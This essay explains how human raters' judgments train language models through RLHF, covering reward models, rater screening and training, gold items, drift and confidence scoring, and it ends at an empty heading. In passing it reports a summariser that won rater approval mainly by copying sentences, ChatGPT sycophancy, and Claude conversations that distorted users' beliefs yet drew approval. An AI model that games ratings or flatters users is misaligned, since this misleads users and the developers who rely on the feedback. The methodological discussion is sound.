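# Calibration and social pressure in human raters who provide feedback for model training

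## How human ratings become a training signal

Human raters are people, paid or unpaid, who judge a language model's responses for AI developers. A rater may choose the better of two responses, score a single response against written guidelines, or press a thumbs-up button during a chat. Developers use these judgments to train models and to check whether a new model improves on the old one. As in marking exam essays, two raters can read the same guideline differently, and a rater can feel certain and be wrong. A rater who learns what a colleague or supervisor thinks may also change an answer for reasons that have little to do with the response. Work on raters' standards and certainty is usually called calibration, and the influence of colleagues and supervisors is usually called social pressure. Rating errors matter more than errors in marking a single exam, because a model trained on the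 ratings repeats their errors in conversations that no rater saw.

### From one rating to an updated model

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the part of post-training that relies most on human raters.

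Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described the classic method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used a screening test to choose 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. The team fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked competing model outputs, and the team used these rankings, on a set of about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, which predicts a score for any response. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its outputs scored highly with the reward model. This step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 even when InstructGPT had about a hundredth as many parameters.

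Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) gives two responses to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The first tells them to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The second acknowledges the stress, then suggests doing one quick practice run and choosing one or two main points. If a rater reads both and picks the second, the record of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response is called a preference label.

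The label is relative. As Lambert points out, both responses may be wrong, and the chosen one only has to be less wrong than the other. The label can also leave out information the rater gave. An early interface at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let raters mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but training used only which response they preferred.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. To learn from comparisons it needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

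$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A 75% preference means odds of three to one, so the score gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. A 90% preference requires a gap of ln 9, or about 2.20. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten to every score changes none of them, and a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself.

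Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. Suppose the model scores A 1.10 higher than B, which gives A a probability of 0.75. The penalty is 0.29 if a rater picks A and 1.39 if a rater picks B. Each label also pushes the gap between the scores towards the rater's choice, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the other response, which is 0.25 when the rater picks A and 0.75 when the rater picks B. If 75 out of 100 raters choose A, the pushes in each direction (75 × 0.25 and 25 × 0.75) cancel and the gap stays the same. In this idealised case, the reward model reproduces the split among its raters. Training treats the other 25 labels the same way whether those raters had different tastes, misread the question or clicked carelessly.

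Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, accept that the Bradley-Terry model works well but question why, since it was originally meant to rank players in games and raters compare only a small fraction of the possible pairs of responses. Lambert points out, in *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with his book, that a single score has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone and length together, and that it also reflects the rater's culture and the layout of the screen.

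The final step adjusts the policy, meaning the language model in training, viewed as a set of probabilities over possible responses. The policy writes several responses to a new prompt, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring responses more likely. If raters tended to favour the sympathetic reply about the presentation, replies about exams and job interviews will probably become more sympathetic too. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference labels, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

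A developer may run this process once or keep it going. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of labels, from online RLHF, in which raters label new responses as the model changes. Fresh labels help because models write differently and a reward model does best on the kind of text it has seen. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers labels weekly for six weeks. The first weeks go largely to agreeing on goals and methods, and the developer can expect to discard a larger share of those early batches.

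### Who the raters are and where their ratings go

Crowdworkers do short tasks on an online platform, usually paid per task and with little contact with the developer. Contracted generalists work for a vendor over months and follow detailed guidelines. Specialists, such as physicians or physicists, rate responses that a generalist cannot check. Chatbot users also supply ratings when they press thumbs up or down or choose between two responses shown side by side. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular models.

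The best public description of such a workforce is Bansal's (2025) Guardian article *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, which draws on interviews with ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates the output of Google's Gemini models. GlobalLogic divided its raters into generalists, paid from $16 an hour, and "super raters", paid from $21, who included small groups with specialised knowledge. Most of the early recruits were teachers. One rater described the basic task as reading a prompt and two responses, choosing the response that best fitted the guidelines, and rating it for any violations.

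Such a rating may train a model or only evaluate one. In training, it is used to update the reward model or the policy itself. In evaluation, the developer counts how often raters prefer the new version or find a fault. User feedback can serve either purpose, and the user usually cannot tell which. The same raters may also do both jobs. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors evaluate models trained on the contractors' own labels, so they added a check with raters who had produced no training data. The new raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This makes it less likely that the model had just learned the tastes of 40 people, although the paper still describes the result as alignment to "a specific group of people". The check would not reveal a fault in the instructions if both groups used the same ones.

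Google told the Guardian that its contract raters' ratings are one of many data points that help it measure its systems, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* carried a nearly identical statement in December 2024. Google makes the same distinction on its help page about Search, where it says that it uses raters' responses to evaluate changes, but that they don't directly affect how results are ranked.

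The word "directly" does not rule out an indirect effect. If ratings help decide which candidate model Google releases, they affect what users read even though no rating enters a training run. The raters' accounts do not settle the matter. One told Bansal that they had no idea how their work was used, while another said that she also entered information into the model. The distinction between training and evaluation matters to anyone who runs a rating programme, because an error in a training label can become a recurring fault in the model, whereas an error in an evaluation leads the developer to choose the wrong model. When the same misunderstanding affects both, raters will approve the fault that training produced.

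### What human ratings still do

AI systems now do much of the judging that people did in 2022, largely because they cost less. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a judgment by an AI model costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early large-scale case, a model compares two responses using written principles. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and developers use the result as the reward. In a newer variant, a model grades responses against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt.

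In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write that human feedback still plays a central role in post-training, although post-training has moved well beyond human feedback alone. Two of the study's four authors are from Anthropic. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) likewise finds that most model providers depend heavily on RLHF, and criticizes how little they disclose about it.

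Lambert gives the most detailed account of how the work is divided between people and models. Models now write most example answers better than most people can at scale, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. The evidence on preference labels conflicts. Academic studies find that AI labels perform about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, AI judges do most of the judging, while people create the benchmarks and reference answers. No laboratory's exact mix is public, so the case that human ratings still matter rests on general statements by insiders and on companies' considerable spending. Arena, for example, which grew out of a public website where visitors compare anonymous models, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell such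 comparisons to businesses.

When AI produces most of the labels, a few human judgments may influence many automatic ones. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people verified a small set of preference pairs under a strict protocol, and language models labelled more pairs using the human preferences as a guide. Reward models built from this first stage then selected data at scale without further human supervision. This approach needs fewer raters, but a mistake in the human set can spread to many machine labels.

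### Calibration, reliability and validity

Calibration has two meanings in this field, and they call for different remedies. Rater calibration means getting raters to apply the same standard, so that a response which gets four points from one rater gets four from another, for the same reasons. Programmes pursue it with training, discussion of examples and gold items, which are test items with predetermined answers. Confidence calibration is the match between how sure a rater claims to be and how often the rater is right. If a well-calibrated rater says "80% sure" about a hundred comparisons, about eighty of those judgments are correct. Raters can have either kind of calibration without the other. For example, a team that shares a standard can still be overconfident.

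Reliability is the extent to which ratings would repeat with other raters or on another occasion, while validity is the extent to which they measure what they are meant to measure. If raters always pick the longer response, they will almost always agree with one another, so their ratings will be highly reliable but nearly worthless as a measure of accuracy. In a less artificial case, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with Claude that might distort their beliefs or take over decisions that depend on their own values. They acknowledge that some people may simply want to defer to an AI system. But if a thumbs-up is supposed to measure lasting benefit to the user, its validity is doubtful, however consistently people give it.

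### Independent and shared error

Suppose nine raters compare two responses, A and B, and A is better by the standard the developer intends. Each rater has a 30% chance of choosing B, and their mistakes have unrelated causes, such as overlooking a wrong date, being tired or disliking the tone. The majority is then right about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a single rater. Even without a vote, labels that split 70 to 30 produce a Bradley-Terry gap of ln(7/3), about 0.85, in favour of A, so the errors narrow the gap but don't reverse it.

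Suppose a guideline tells nine raters to prefer the more complete response, and all nine take "complete" to mean "long". Response A answers the question fully in two paragraphs, and response B says the same in two pages. All nine choose B, and more raters with the same misreading would also choose B. Because no label favors A, the reward model learns the mistake as a strong preference, and training can then amplify it.

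The same contrast holds for scores. Let each rater's score equal the right score plus an error b that all raters share, plus a personal error that averages zero and has variance σ². The expected squared error of the mean of n raters is then

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If raters share an error of half a point and their individual errors have a variance of one, the expected squared error of the average rating is 1.25 with one rater, 0.36 with nine and 0.25 with nine hundred. The first few dozen raters provide almost all the benefit of averaging, and after that the money would be better spent on fixing the instructions.

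This also qualifies Lambert's rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data is less noisy but more biased. The rule applies when raters make different mistakes. Shared instructions, a shared pay scheme or deference to a confident colleague can lead raters to make the same mistakes, so that human errors become as systematic as a machine's. Agreement among the raters will not reveal the problem, since the nine who misread the guideline agree completely. A gold item can reveal it, if whoever set the answer did not misread the guideline in the same way.

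## Choosing raters and calibrating them to a standard

A developer usually calibrates raters in a set order. It first writes guidelines with worked examples, then gives candidates a screening test. Those who pass do a practice round, check their answers against reference answers and discuss the ones they missed. The developer certifies the raters who reach a threshold, then hides gold items, which have known answers, in their ordinary work. It also repeats the calibration from time to time because raters drift, meaning that the standard they apply slowly changes. Few published projects followed every step, and some of the best known skipped most of them.

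### Writing the guidelines

Part of the case for detailed guidelines comes from a project whose raters learned the wrong standard. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI experiment, paid raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the Reddit posts 71% of the time and from the news articles 98% of the time. Copied sentences usually stay true, but copying was not what the researchers meant by a good summary. Using the majority vote of three raters for each verdict had not prevented the problem.

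Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took up the same task and tried to close the gap between researchers' and raters' ideas of quality. They compared many summaries themselves, hired a few raters, and discussed disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. Their seven-point scale for accuracy leaves little to raters' taste. A score of 1 means the summary is completely wrong or made up, 4 means it makes at least one substantial claim that the post does not, and 7 means nothing in it is incorrect or misleading. Any addition, however small, caps the score at 5. The instructions for comparing two summaries were looser. The researchers listed six qualities in rough order of importance and told raters they would learn the trade-offs through practice and feedback.

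In the written instructions for their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put a truthful and harmless response above a more helpful one in most cases. The exception was a response that was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside high-stakes areas such as medical or legal advice. They also dropped a question that asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", because it made raters speculate about how someone might use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the response contains violent content.

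Vague criteria can make careful raters look careless. For the safety dataset *BeaverTails* (2023), 70 full-time crowdworkers judged whether answers to harmful questions were harmless. They and the researchers disagreed about whether a harmless answer also had to be correct, and about how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control. The researchers concluded that their criteria were too simple, and agreement rose by about 15% after they changed them. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Some of the disagreement about overall preference probably arose because raters saw the same qualities in a response but weighed them differently.

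Outsiders know about OpenAI's current instructions through a leak. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported for the news site 404 Media on hundreds of contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads a user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of responses. The scale runs from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. Writing the summary makes the contractor decide what the request means before scoring anything. It could also help a supervisor tell whether an odd score came from a misread prompt or from a different standard. Stiennon's team had used a similar method, in which raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

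One Project Lily guide asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors steering ChatGPT away from sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm a user's view even when it is wrong. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* also lists patronising tones, emojis and "AI-speak" as faults. It reports that ChatGPT may say it found information but may not claim personal experience, for example as a chef. A rater could apply that rule almost mechanically, but flattery is harder to judge. If a user shares a weak business plan, two contractors may disagree about whether a reply is warm or flattering, and only worked examples are likely to help them agree. According to the same article, contractors flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy. This limits how much sycophancy they can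 catch, because a rater who does not notice that the user is wrong will see an agreeable reply as a good one.

### Screening candidates

Ouyang and colleagues screened candidate raters by checking whether they agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and how to rank responses. They also scored answers that candidates wrote to delicate prompts, and asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but the final choice was subjective.

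Anthropic's researchers screened raters more lightly for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They invited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and looked closely at the roughly 20 who produced about 80% of the data. They kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who write well also judge well, and a conversation is easier to assess than a set of labels. Raters largely used their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. The researchers hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

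When the researchers later checked the labels, they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time. Raters also often preferred responses with web links that did not work, although the instructions told them that "lying isn't helpful". The researchers had not expected much fact-checking, but raters who don't open links will all make this same error. A few screening items with dead links would have shown the problem before the main work began.

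A screening test also makes mistakes of its own. Take 20 gold items, each a choice between two responses, with a pass mark of 16. If a rater is right with probability p on each item, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=16}^{20} \binom{20}{k} p^k (1-p)^{20-k}$$

About 24% of raters who are right 70% of the time pass this test, and about 17% of raters who are right 85% of the time fail it. If the candidates are split evenly between the two groups, about 22% of those who pass are the weaker raters. Raising the pass mark to 17 lets through only 11% of the weaker raters but turns away 35% of the better ones. Allowing retakes also lets more weaker raters through. A weaker rater who may take three versions of the test has a 56% chance of passing at least one.

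A longer test reduces both errors. With 100 items and a pass mark of 80, about 2% of the weaker raters pass and about 7% of the better ones fail. Few candidates will complete a test that long, so it makes sense to use a short test as a first filter and gather the rest of the evidence from gold items in the paid work. If one comparison in ten is a gold item, a rater completes 100 of them in 1,000 comparisons.

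The harm done by weak raters is less certain than a strict pass mark implies. Stiennon and colleagues tried excluding workers with lower agreement rates, but this did not improve their reward model. That would make sense if the weaker raters' errors were independent. But the team had been firing its lowest performers all along, so the result provides little evidence about raters who click at random. It also provides no evidence about raters who are consistently wrong, the group for which screening is most useful.

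### Practice against reference answers

Personnel psychologists have studied the practice round for decades, because companies need supervisors to rate employees by a common standard. An older form of training warned supervisors about typical errors, such as scoring everyone too high or letting one good quality raise every other score. *Effects of Rater Training* (Bernardin and Pence, 1980) found that such warnings could change the spread of the scores while making them less accurate. A supervisor warned against high scores may lower even the accurate ones.

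Frame-of-reference training teaches raters the standard. The trainer defines each dimension of performance and shows what poor, average and good work looks like on it. Trainees then rate practice cases, usually videos or written descriptions, and compare their scores with reference scores from experts. The trainer explains each gap by pointing to the behaviour that should have raised or lowered the score. For model outputs, the equivalent is to show a rater two responses, reveal which one the researchers chose, and point out the sentence that decided their choice.

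Woehr and Huffcutt's (1994) meta-analysis, *Rater Training for Performance Appraisal*, found that this training improved accuracy by about 0.83 standard deviations, the largest gain of the methods compared. *Rater Training Revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included more studies and found a smaller average effect, about 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 puts the average trained rater ahead of about 69% of untrained ones, a worthwhile gain for a few hours of training. However, most of the evidence comes from laboratory studies, often with students rating staged performances, and these studies measure accuracy as closeness to experts' scores. How far the gain carries over to rating language-model responses, and how many weeks it lasts, are open questions.

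Stiennon and colleagues used much the same method without calling it that. New raters were paid to work through a shared set of comparisons, and on some of these they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept the raters who met minimum standards for speed and agreement. Afterwards, raters could ask questions in a chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements with a researcher on a video call.

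Discussion works best if raters have already recorded their own scores. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), two people with surgical knowledge independently scored 30 comments on a five-point scale, without seeing an AI rater's scores. They then discussed only the comments where they differed by two points or more. If both had independently chosen the same score and the AI had chosen a different one, the comment became a new example in the rubric. This last step would also be useful for human raters, because items they often get wrong are good candidates to add to the guidelines.

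Clinical research has traditionally set stricter standards for raters. *ADAPTS* (Vail, Cicconet and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that scores depression and anxiety from recorded interviews, which required trustworthy human scores for comparison. The raters were psychologists, social workers and doctoral students. Before data collection, each rater, even one with a professional licence, had to qualify on the study's scale by reaching an intraclass correlation (ICC) of at least 0.8. The ICC measures how closely raters' scores match on the same cases. All the raters then attended weekly calibration and quality checks.

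Practice without feedback on particular items seems to do much less. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify 20 persuasion techniques in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, then 174 or 175 others, then the first 30 again from scratch, all within about a month. They had training on the definitions and a question session after the first round, but the researchers kept example texts out of that session to avoid influencing particular judgments.

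By the end the raters worked faster, and their average certainty had risen from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, but their agreement barely changed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, went from 0.319 to 0.327, and the difference was not statistically significant. Alpha rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among psychologists and communication experts and went from 0.290 to 0.286 among adolescents, parents and teachers. Individual raters were not very consistent either. When they saw a text for the second time, they kept about 65% of their technique labels on average.

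Markiewicz and colleagues read the results as a sign of growing competence, especially among the experts. They point out that models did slightly better with the later labels. With 30 labelled examples in its prompt, a model scored 0.536 for overlap with the raters' labels, against 0.521 with examples from the first round. But the same raters had made the test labels between the two rounds, so the gain may show only that they had settled into their own habits. People who run rating programmes should not take a rater's growing confidence as evidence of growing accuracy.

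### What the agreement figures mean

Developers often report agreement as proof that calibration worked. In Stiennon's project, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Agreement of 73% can reflect higher individual accuracy, because two people who are each right 84% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on only about 73% of two-way choices. Agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

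When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that gain probably reflected better judgments, since one researcher may point out an error the other missed. However, two people who have just talked no longer give independent answers, so the 95% doesn't measure how accurate either of them is.

In Ouyang's project, the screened raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group from the same vendors, who took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of good selection. The gap does not show that screening made raters worse, because the two groups may have compared different responses. The screening also tested for sensitivity to harmful content, which could well lead raters to notice more and so disagree more.

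The figures are even harder to compare across projects. The 63% at Anthropic came from open-ended conversations, whereas Stiennon's raters compared short summaries of the same post. In the 2019 OpenAI experiment, raters chose the most positive of four texts, so guessing would have given 25% agreement, and the researchers agreed with the raters 38% of the time.

If researchers agree with each other 73% of the time, many of them would fail a test of gold items that uses one researcher's choices as the answers and has a pass mark of 80%. The usual solution is to keep only items on which several judges independently agree. Those items are easier than the ordinary work, so a rater's score on them will tend to overstate their accuracy on everything else.

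### Checks during the work

Certification shows how a rater performed on one day, with full knowledge that it was a test. Hidden gold items sample ordinary attention instead. They need to look like the rest of the work and to change often, because raters who share a chat room will soon recognise an item that keeps coming back. (What happens to a rater who fails them affects the ratings too, since a penalty gives people a reason to guess the expected answer.)

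Stiennon and colleagues drew about 10–20% of each rater's questions from a pool that other raters also answered. These shared questions were not strictly gold items, but they showed who disagreed with whom, and the team could show raters those cases to help them improve. The *BeaverTails* team required the batches it inspected to reach at least 90% agreement. Such a rule catches bad batches before they enter training, but not when the inspectors share the raters' misunderstanding.

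To look for drift, Stiennon's team included comparisons between one fixed model's summaries and the original human-written ones in most batches. Because the model did not change, a change in how often raters preferred its summaries would suggest that the raters had changed. The rate stayed roughly constant. This check takes little extra work and any programme can copy it, but it misses changes that cancel out, such as half the raters becoming stricter about length while the other half become more lenient. Giving each rater some of their own old items again would reveal these changes, provided that enough time has passed for them to forget their answers.

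Weekly meetings, as in the *ADAPTS* protocol, keep raters' scores close to one another, but a group that calibrates only against itself can drift together. An outside judge can help catch this. Vail and colleagues asked a senior rater with 13 years' experience of quality reviews to score recordings with large discrepancies, without seeing the earlier scores. Across the interviews with the largest initial discrepancies, the original human scores differed from the senior rater's by a total of 26 points, and the AI system's scores by 22, with each interview scored from 0 to 52. Because these were the worst cases, the figures don't measure the raters' usual accuracy, but they suggest that an ICC threshold and weekly checks still leave some serious errors.

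### When calibration goes wrong

Every step so far assumes that the reference answers are right. Suppose that the author of the 20-item test takes "complete" to mean "long", like the nine raters in the earlier example, and so gets 4 of the 20 reference answers wrong. A flawless rater now scores exactly 16. The probability that a rater who is right 85% of the time passes falls from 83% to about 21%. A rater who shares the author's mistake on those four items and is right only 70% of the time on the other 16 passes 45% of the time. The test now selects for the error. Other raters then learn the error in the practice round, and anyone who later returns to the correct reading is marked wrong on the hidden gold items.

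The best protection against wrong gold answers is to have at least two people answer each item independently before it is used, preferably including someone who did not write the guidelines. Raters also need a way to contest an answer. If the strongest raters keep missing the same gold item, the item should be rechecked before the raters are.

Contested questions may have no right answer. If 5 of the 20 items ask whether a response about gun control is acceptable, a careful rater who always disagrees with the test's author on that issue can score at most 15 and will always fail. After a few rounds of hiring, the remaining raters agree with each other and with the developer, who has created the consensus that appears in the data. Agreement in the *BeaverTails* project rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. This could have happened because raters came to understand the criteria or because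 they learned which answers the researchers liked.

Ouyang and colleagues faced a version of this problem. They wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, but they selected them partly by agreement with the researchers about which texts were sensitive. They tried to compensate by asking candidates which cultural groups they could judge. A developer may decide that its model should take a particular position and train raters to apply it. The guidelines should then present the position as a policy, and the developer should not cite the raters' agreement as evidence of what people in general prefer. Otherwise, gold items are safest on points that someone can check, such as a wrong date, a broken link or a missed instruction.

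Frequent changes to the guidelines also undo calibration. A Project Lily reviewer, according to Tom's Hardware, said that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. Some changes are useful because raters find cases that nobody foresaw, and both Ouyang's team and the *BeaverTails* researchers improved their instructions during the work. But each change leaves some raters on the old standard and makes some gold answers out of date, so a rater who correctly follows the new version can fail an item written for the old one. Collecting changes into dated versions, recording the version with each rating, and running a short practice round before a new version takes effect all help. Raters may also need retraining when they move between tasks. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first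 in the final evaluations, so a rater calibrated for the first task would have needed retraining for the second.

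## What to ask: scales, confidence and the option to abstain

A well-calibrated rater can still give only the answers the form allows. If every rater has to give a score, some of the scores will be guesses. The format also affects the judgment itself, since people notice different things when they compare responses than when they score them one at a time.

### Comparisons, scores and rubrics

Pairwise choice is quick and fits the Bradley-Terry model directly. It also cancels differences in severity, a rater's stable tendency to score low or high. Suppose one rater gives response A 60 and response B 50, and a more generous rater gives them 90 and 80. Both prefer A, but if the developer had only the first rater's score for A and the second's for B, B would look 20 points better. However, a pairwise label does not record whether either response is good or how strong the preference was.

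Numeric scores record how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk with 21 language models. Each opening prompt brought up to four answers from different models, which participants rated on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it from raters so that they would not anchor on their earlier scores. The researchers preferred scores partly because developers can convert them into rankings later, but not the reverse. They concede that scoring is more demanding than ranking, which adds noise to each person's ratings, and that scores are harder to compare between people.

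Anchor examples help with the second problem. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a request for help with trafficking children across borders. Between these points, raters relied on their own values. Extreme anchors show which way the scale runs, but two raters can still mean different things by 50. Describing the points in between, as Stiennon's team did for accuracy, takes more work but leaves less to the rater's judgment.

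Scores and comparisons do not always produce the same ranking. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scores from 1 to 7 for two responses seen together against scores for each response seen alone. The resulting rankings disagreed on 58% of 500 comparisons. Some of these cases may have been a tie in one format and a narrow preference in the other. The researchers attribute the disagreement to raters attending to different qualities when they see two responses together. Switching formats during a project can therefore change what the labels measure.

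A rubric replaces the overall judgment with several narrower ones, such as whether the response is correct, complete and clear. In the *Safe RLHF* project, asking about helpfulness and safety separately raised agreement. Separate ratings also show why a response lost, and a developer can later change the weight of each criterion without collecting new ratings. But a rubric misses any quality its author left out. If it covers only accuracy and relevance, a kind reply to a panicking user may get the same score as a curt one.

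A developer also has to decide whether to allow ties. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, describe the usual treatment, which counts a tie as half a vote for each side. The training penalty is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln P(A \succ B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln P(B \succ A)$$

If a tie counts as half a win for each response, the reward model's loss is smallest when both win probabilities are 50%, so a tie pulls the two scores together. Forced choice gives the same result on average if raters who see no difference pick at random. But they may instead have a habit, such as picking the longer response. If 70 out of 100 do so, the reward model learns a score gap of 0.85 between two equally good responses. However, a rater in a hurry can use ties to avoid difficult comparisons. A tie can also mean that both responses are good, that both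 are bad or that the rater cannot tell, so it is worth offering these as separate answers.

The wording of the question matters too. Hatgis-Kessell's team showed people pairs of short routes through a driving game. One route might have earned more points so far while the other reflected better decisions. Changing only the question moved people's choices towards the intended standard, although the effect was significant only for some standards and settings. Training people to apply a standard worked better, but for one standard the effect disappeared in a new domain. The effects may be larger or smaller for chatbot answers than for games. Still, "Which response is better?" leaves raters to choose the standard, so a small pilot with two wordings could help show whether the wording changes their choices.

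### Asking how sure the rater is

Two raters may choose the same response, one after checking a date and the other by guessing. Asking for their confidence can separate the two labels, provided that their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Gold items make it possible to check. A standard measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Let $f_i$ be the probability of being right that the rater states on item $i$, and let $o_i$ be 1 if the rater is right and 0 if not. Over $N$ items, the score is

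$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect score is 0, and lower is better. Suppose a rater gets 70 out of 100 gold items right and states the same confidence on all of them:

| Stated confidence | Penalty for each of 70 right answers | Penalty for each of 30 wrong answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
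| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A rater who is right 70% of the time but always states 90% confidence gets an average Brier score of 0.25, the same as a rater who always says 50% and so claims to know nothing. For a constant stated confidence $f$ and an actual accuracy $p$, the average score is $(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The first term, here 0.04, is the penalty for miscalibration. The second, here 0.21, would remain even if the rater said 70%.

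Because the first term is zero only when $f$ equals $p$, a rater who wants a low Brier score does best by being honest. If the penalty were instead the unsquared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, a rater who expected to be right 70% of the time would do best to claim 100%.

A rater who says 70% on every item and is right 70% of the time is well calibrated, but their confidence doesn't help a developer decide which labels to trust. Suppose another rater says 90% on half the items and 50% on the other half, and is right at exactly those rates. This rater is also right 70% of the time overall, but has a Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.21 for the first rater (lower is better). The second rater's confidence is worth collecting because it shows which labels are more likely to be right.

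Twenty gold items can be enough to catch gross overconfidence. A rater who is right 90% of the time has about a 1% chance of getting 14 or fewer out of 20 right. Detecting smaller errors takes many more items. The result applies only to the kind of question tested, because a rater who is well calibrated about dates may be overconfident about medicine.

### When to weight by confidence

If raters err independently and the developer knows each one's probability $p$ of being right, the best weight for a vote is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. Suppose the developer uses raters' stated confidence as $p$, and one rater says 90% while two others say 70%. The first rater outweighs the other two combined, so the weighted vote always follows the first rater. If all three have stated their accuracy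 correctly, the weighted vote is right 90% of the time, compared with 87% for a simple majority. But if the first rater is also right only 70% of the time, the weighted vote is right 70% of the time, compared with 78% for a simple majority.

Developers should weight a rater's answers by the rater's record. If a rater's 90% answers are right 70% of the time on gold items, the developer should count them as 70% answers. *Design and Evaluation of Crowd-sourcing Platforms Based on Users Confidence Judgments* (2022) describes a system that used both workers' stated confidence and how accurately each worker could judge their own performance, and that made fewer errors than a conventional system.

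Li and Varshney (2017), in *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?*, are more sceptical about confidence reports, based on theory and simulations. Their simulated workers answered yes-or-no questions, could skip any of them, and stated their confidence in a few coarse levels. The best weighting Li and Varshney derived depended on how many questions a worker answered, not on the worker's stated confidence, so they recommend a skip option without confidence reports. However, they used confidence only to estimate the crowd's average accuracy, so their result is weak evidence against using a tested rater's confidence on particular items. They also assumed that workers are honest, but paid raters who learn that confident answers count for more have a reason to claim more confidence. Raters who can see a colleague's confidence may also defer to it.

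### Answers with no preference behind them

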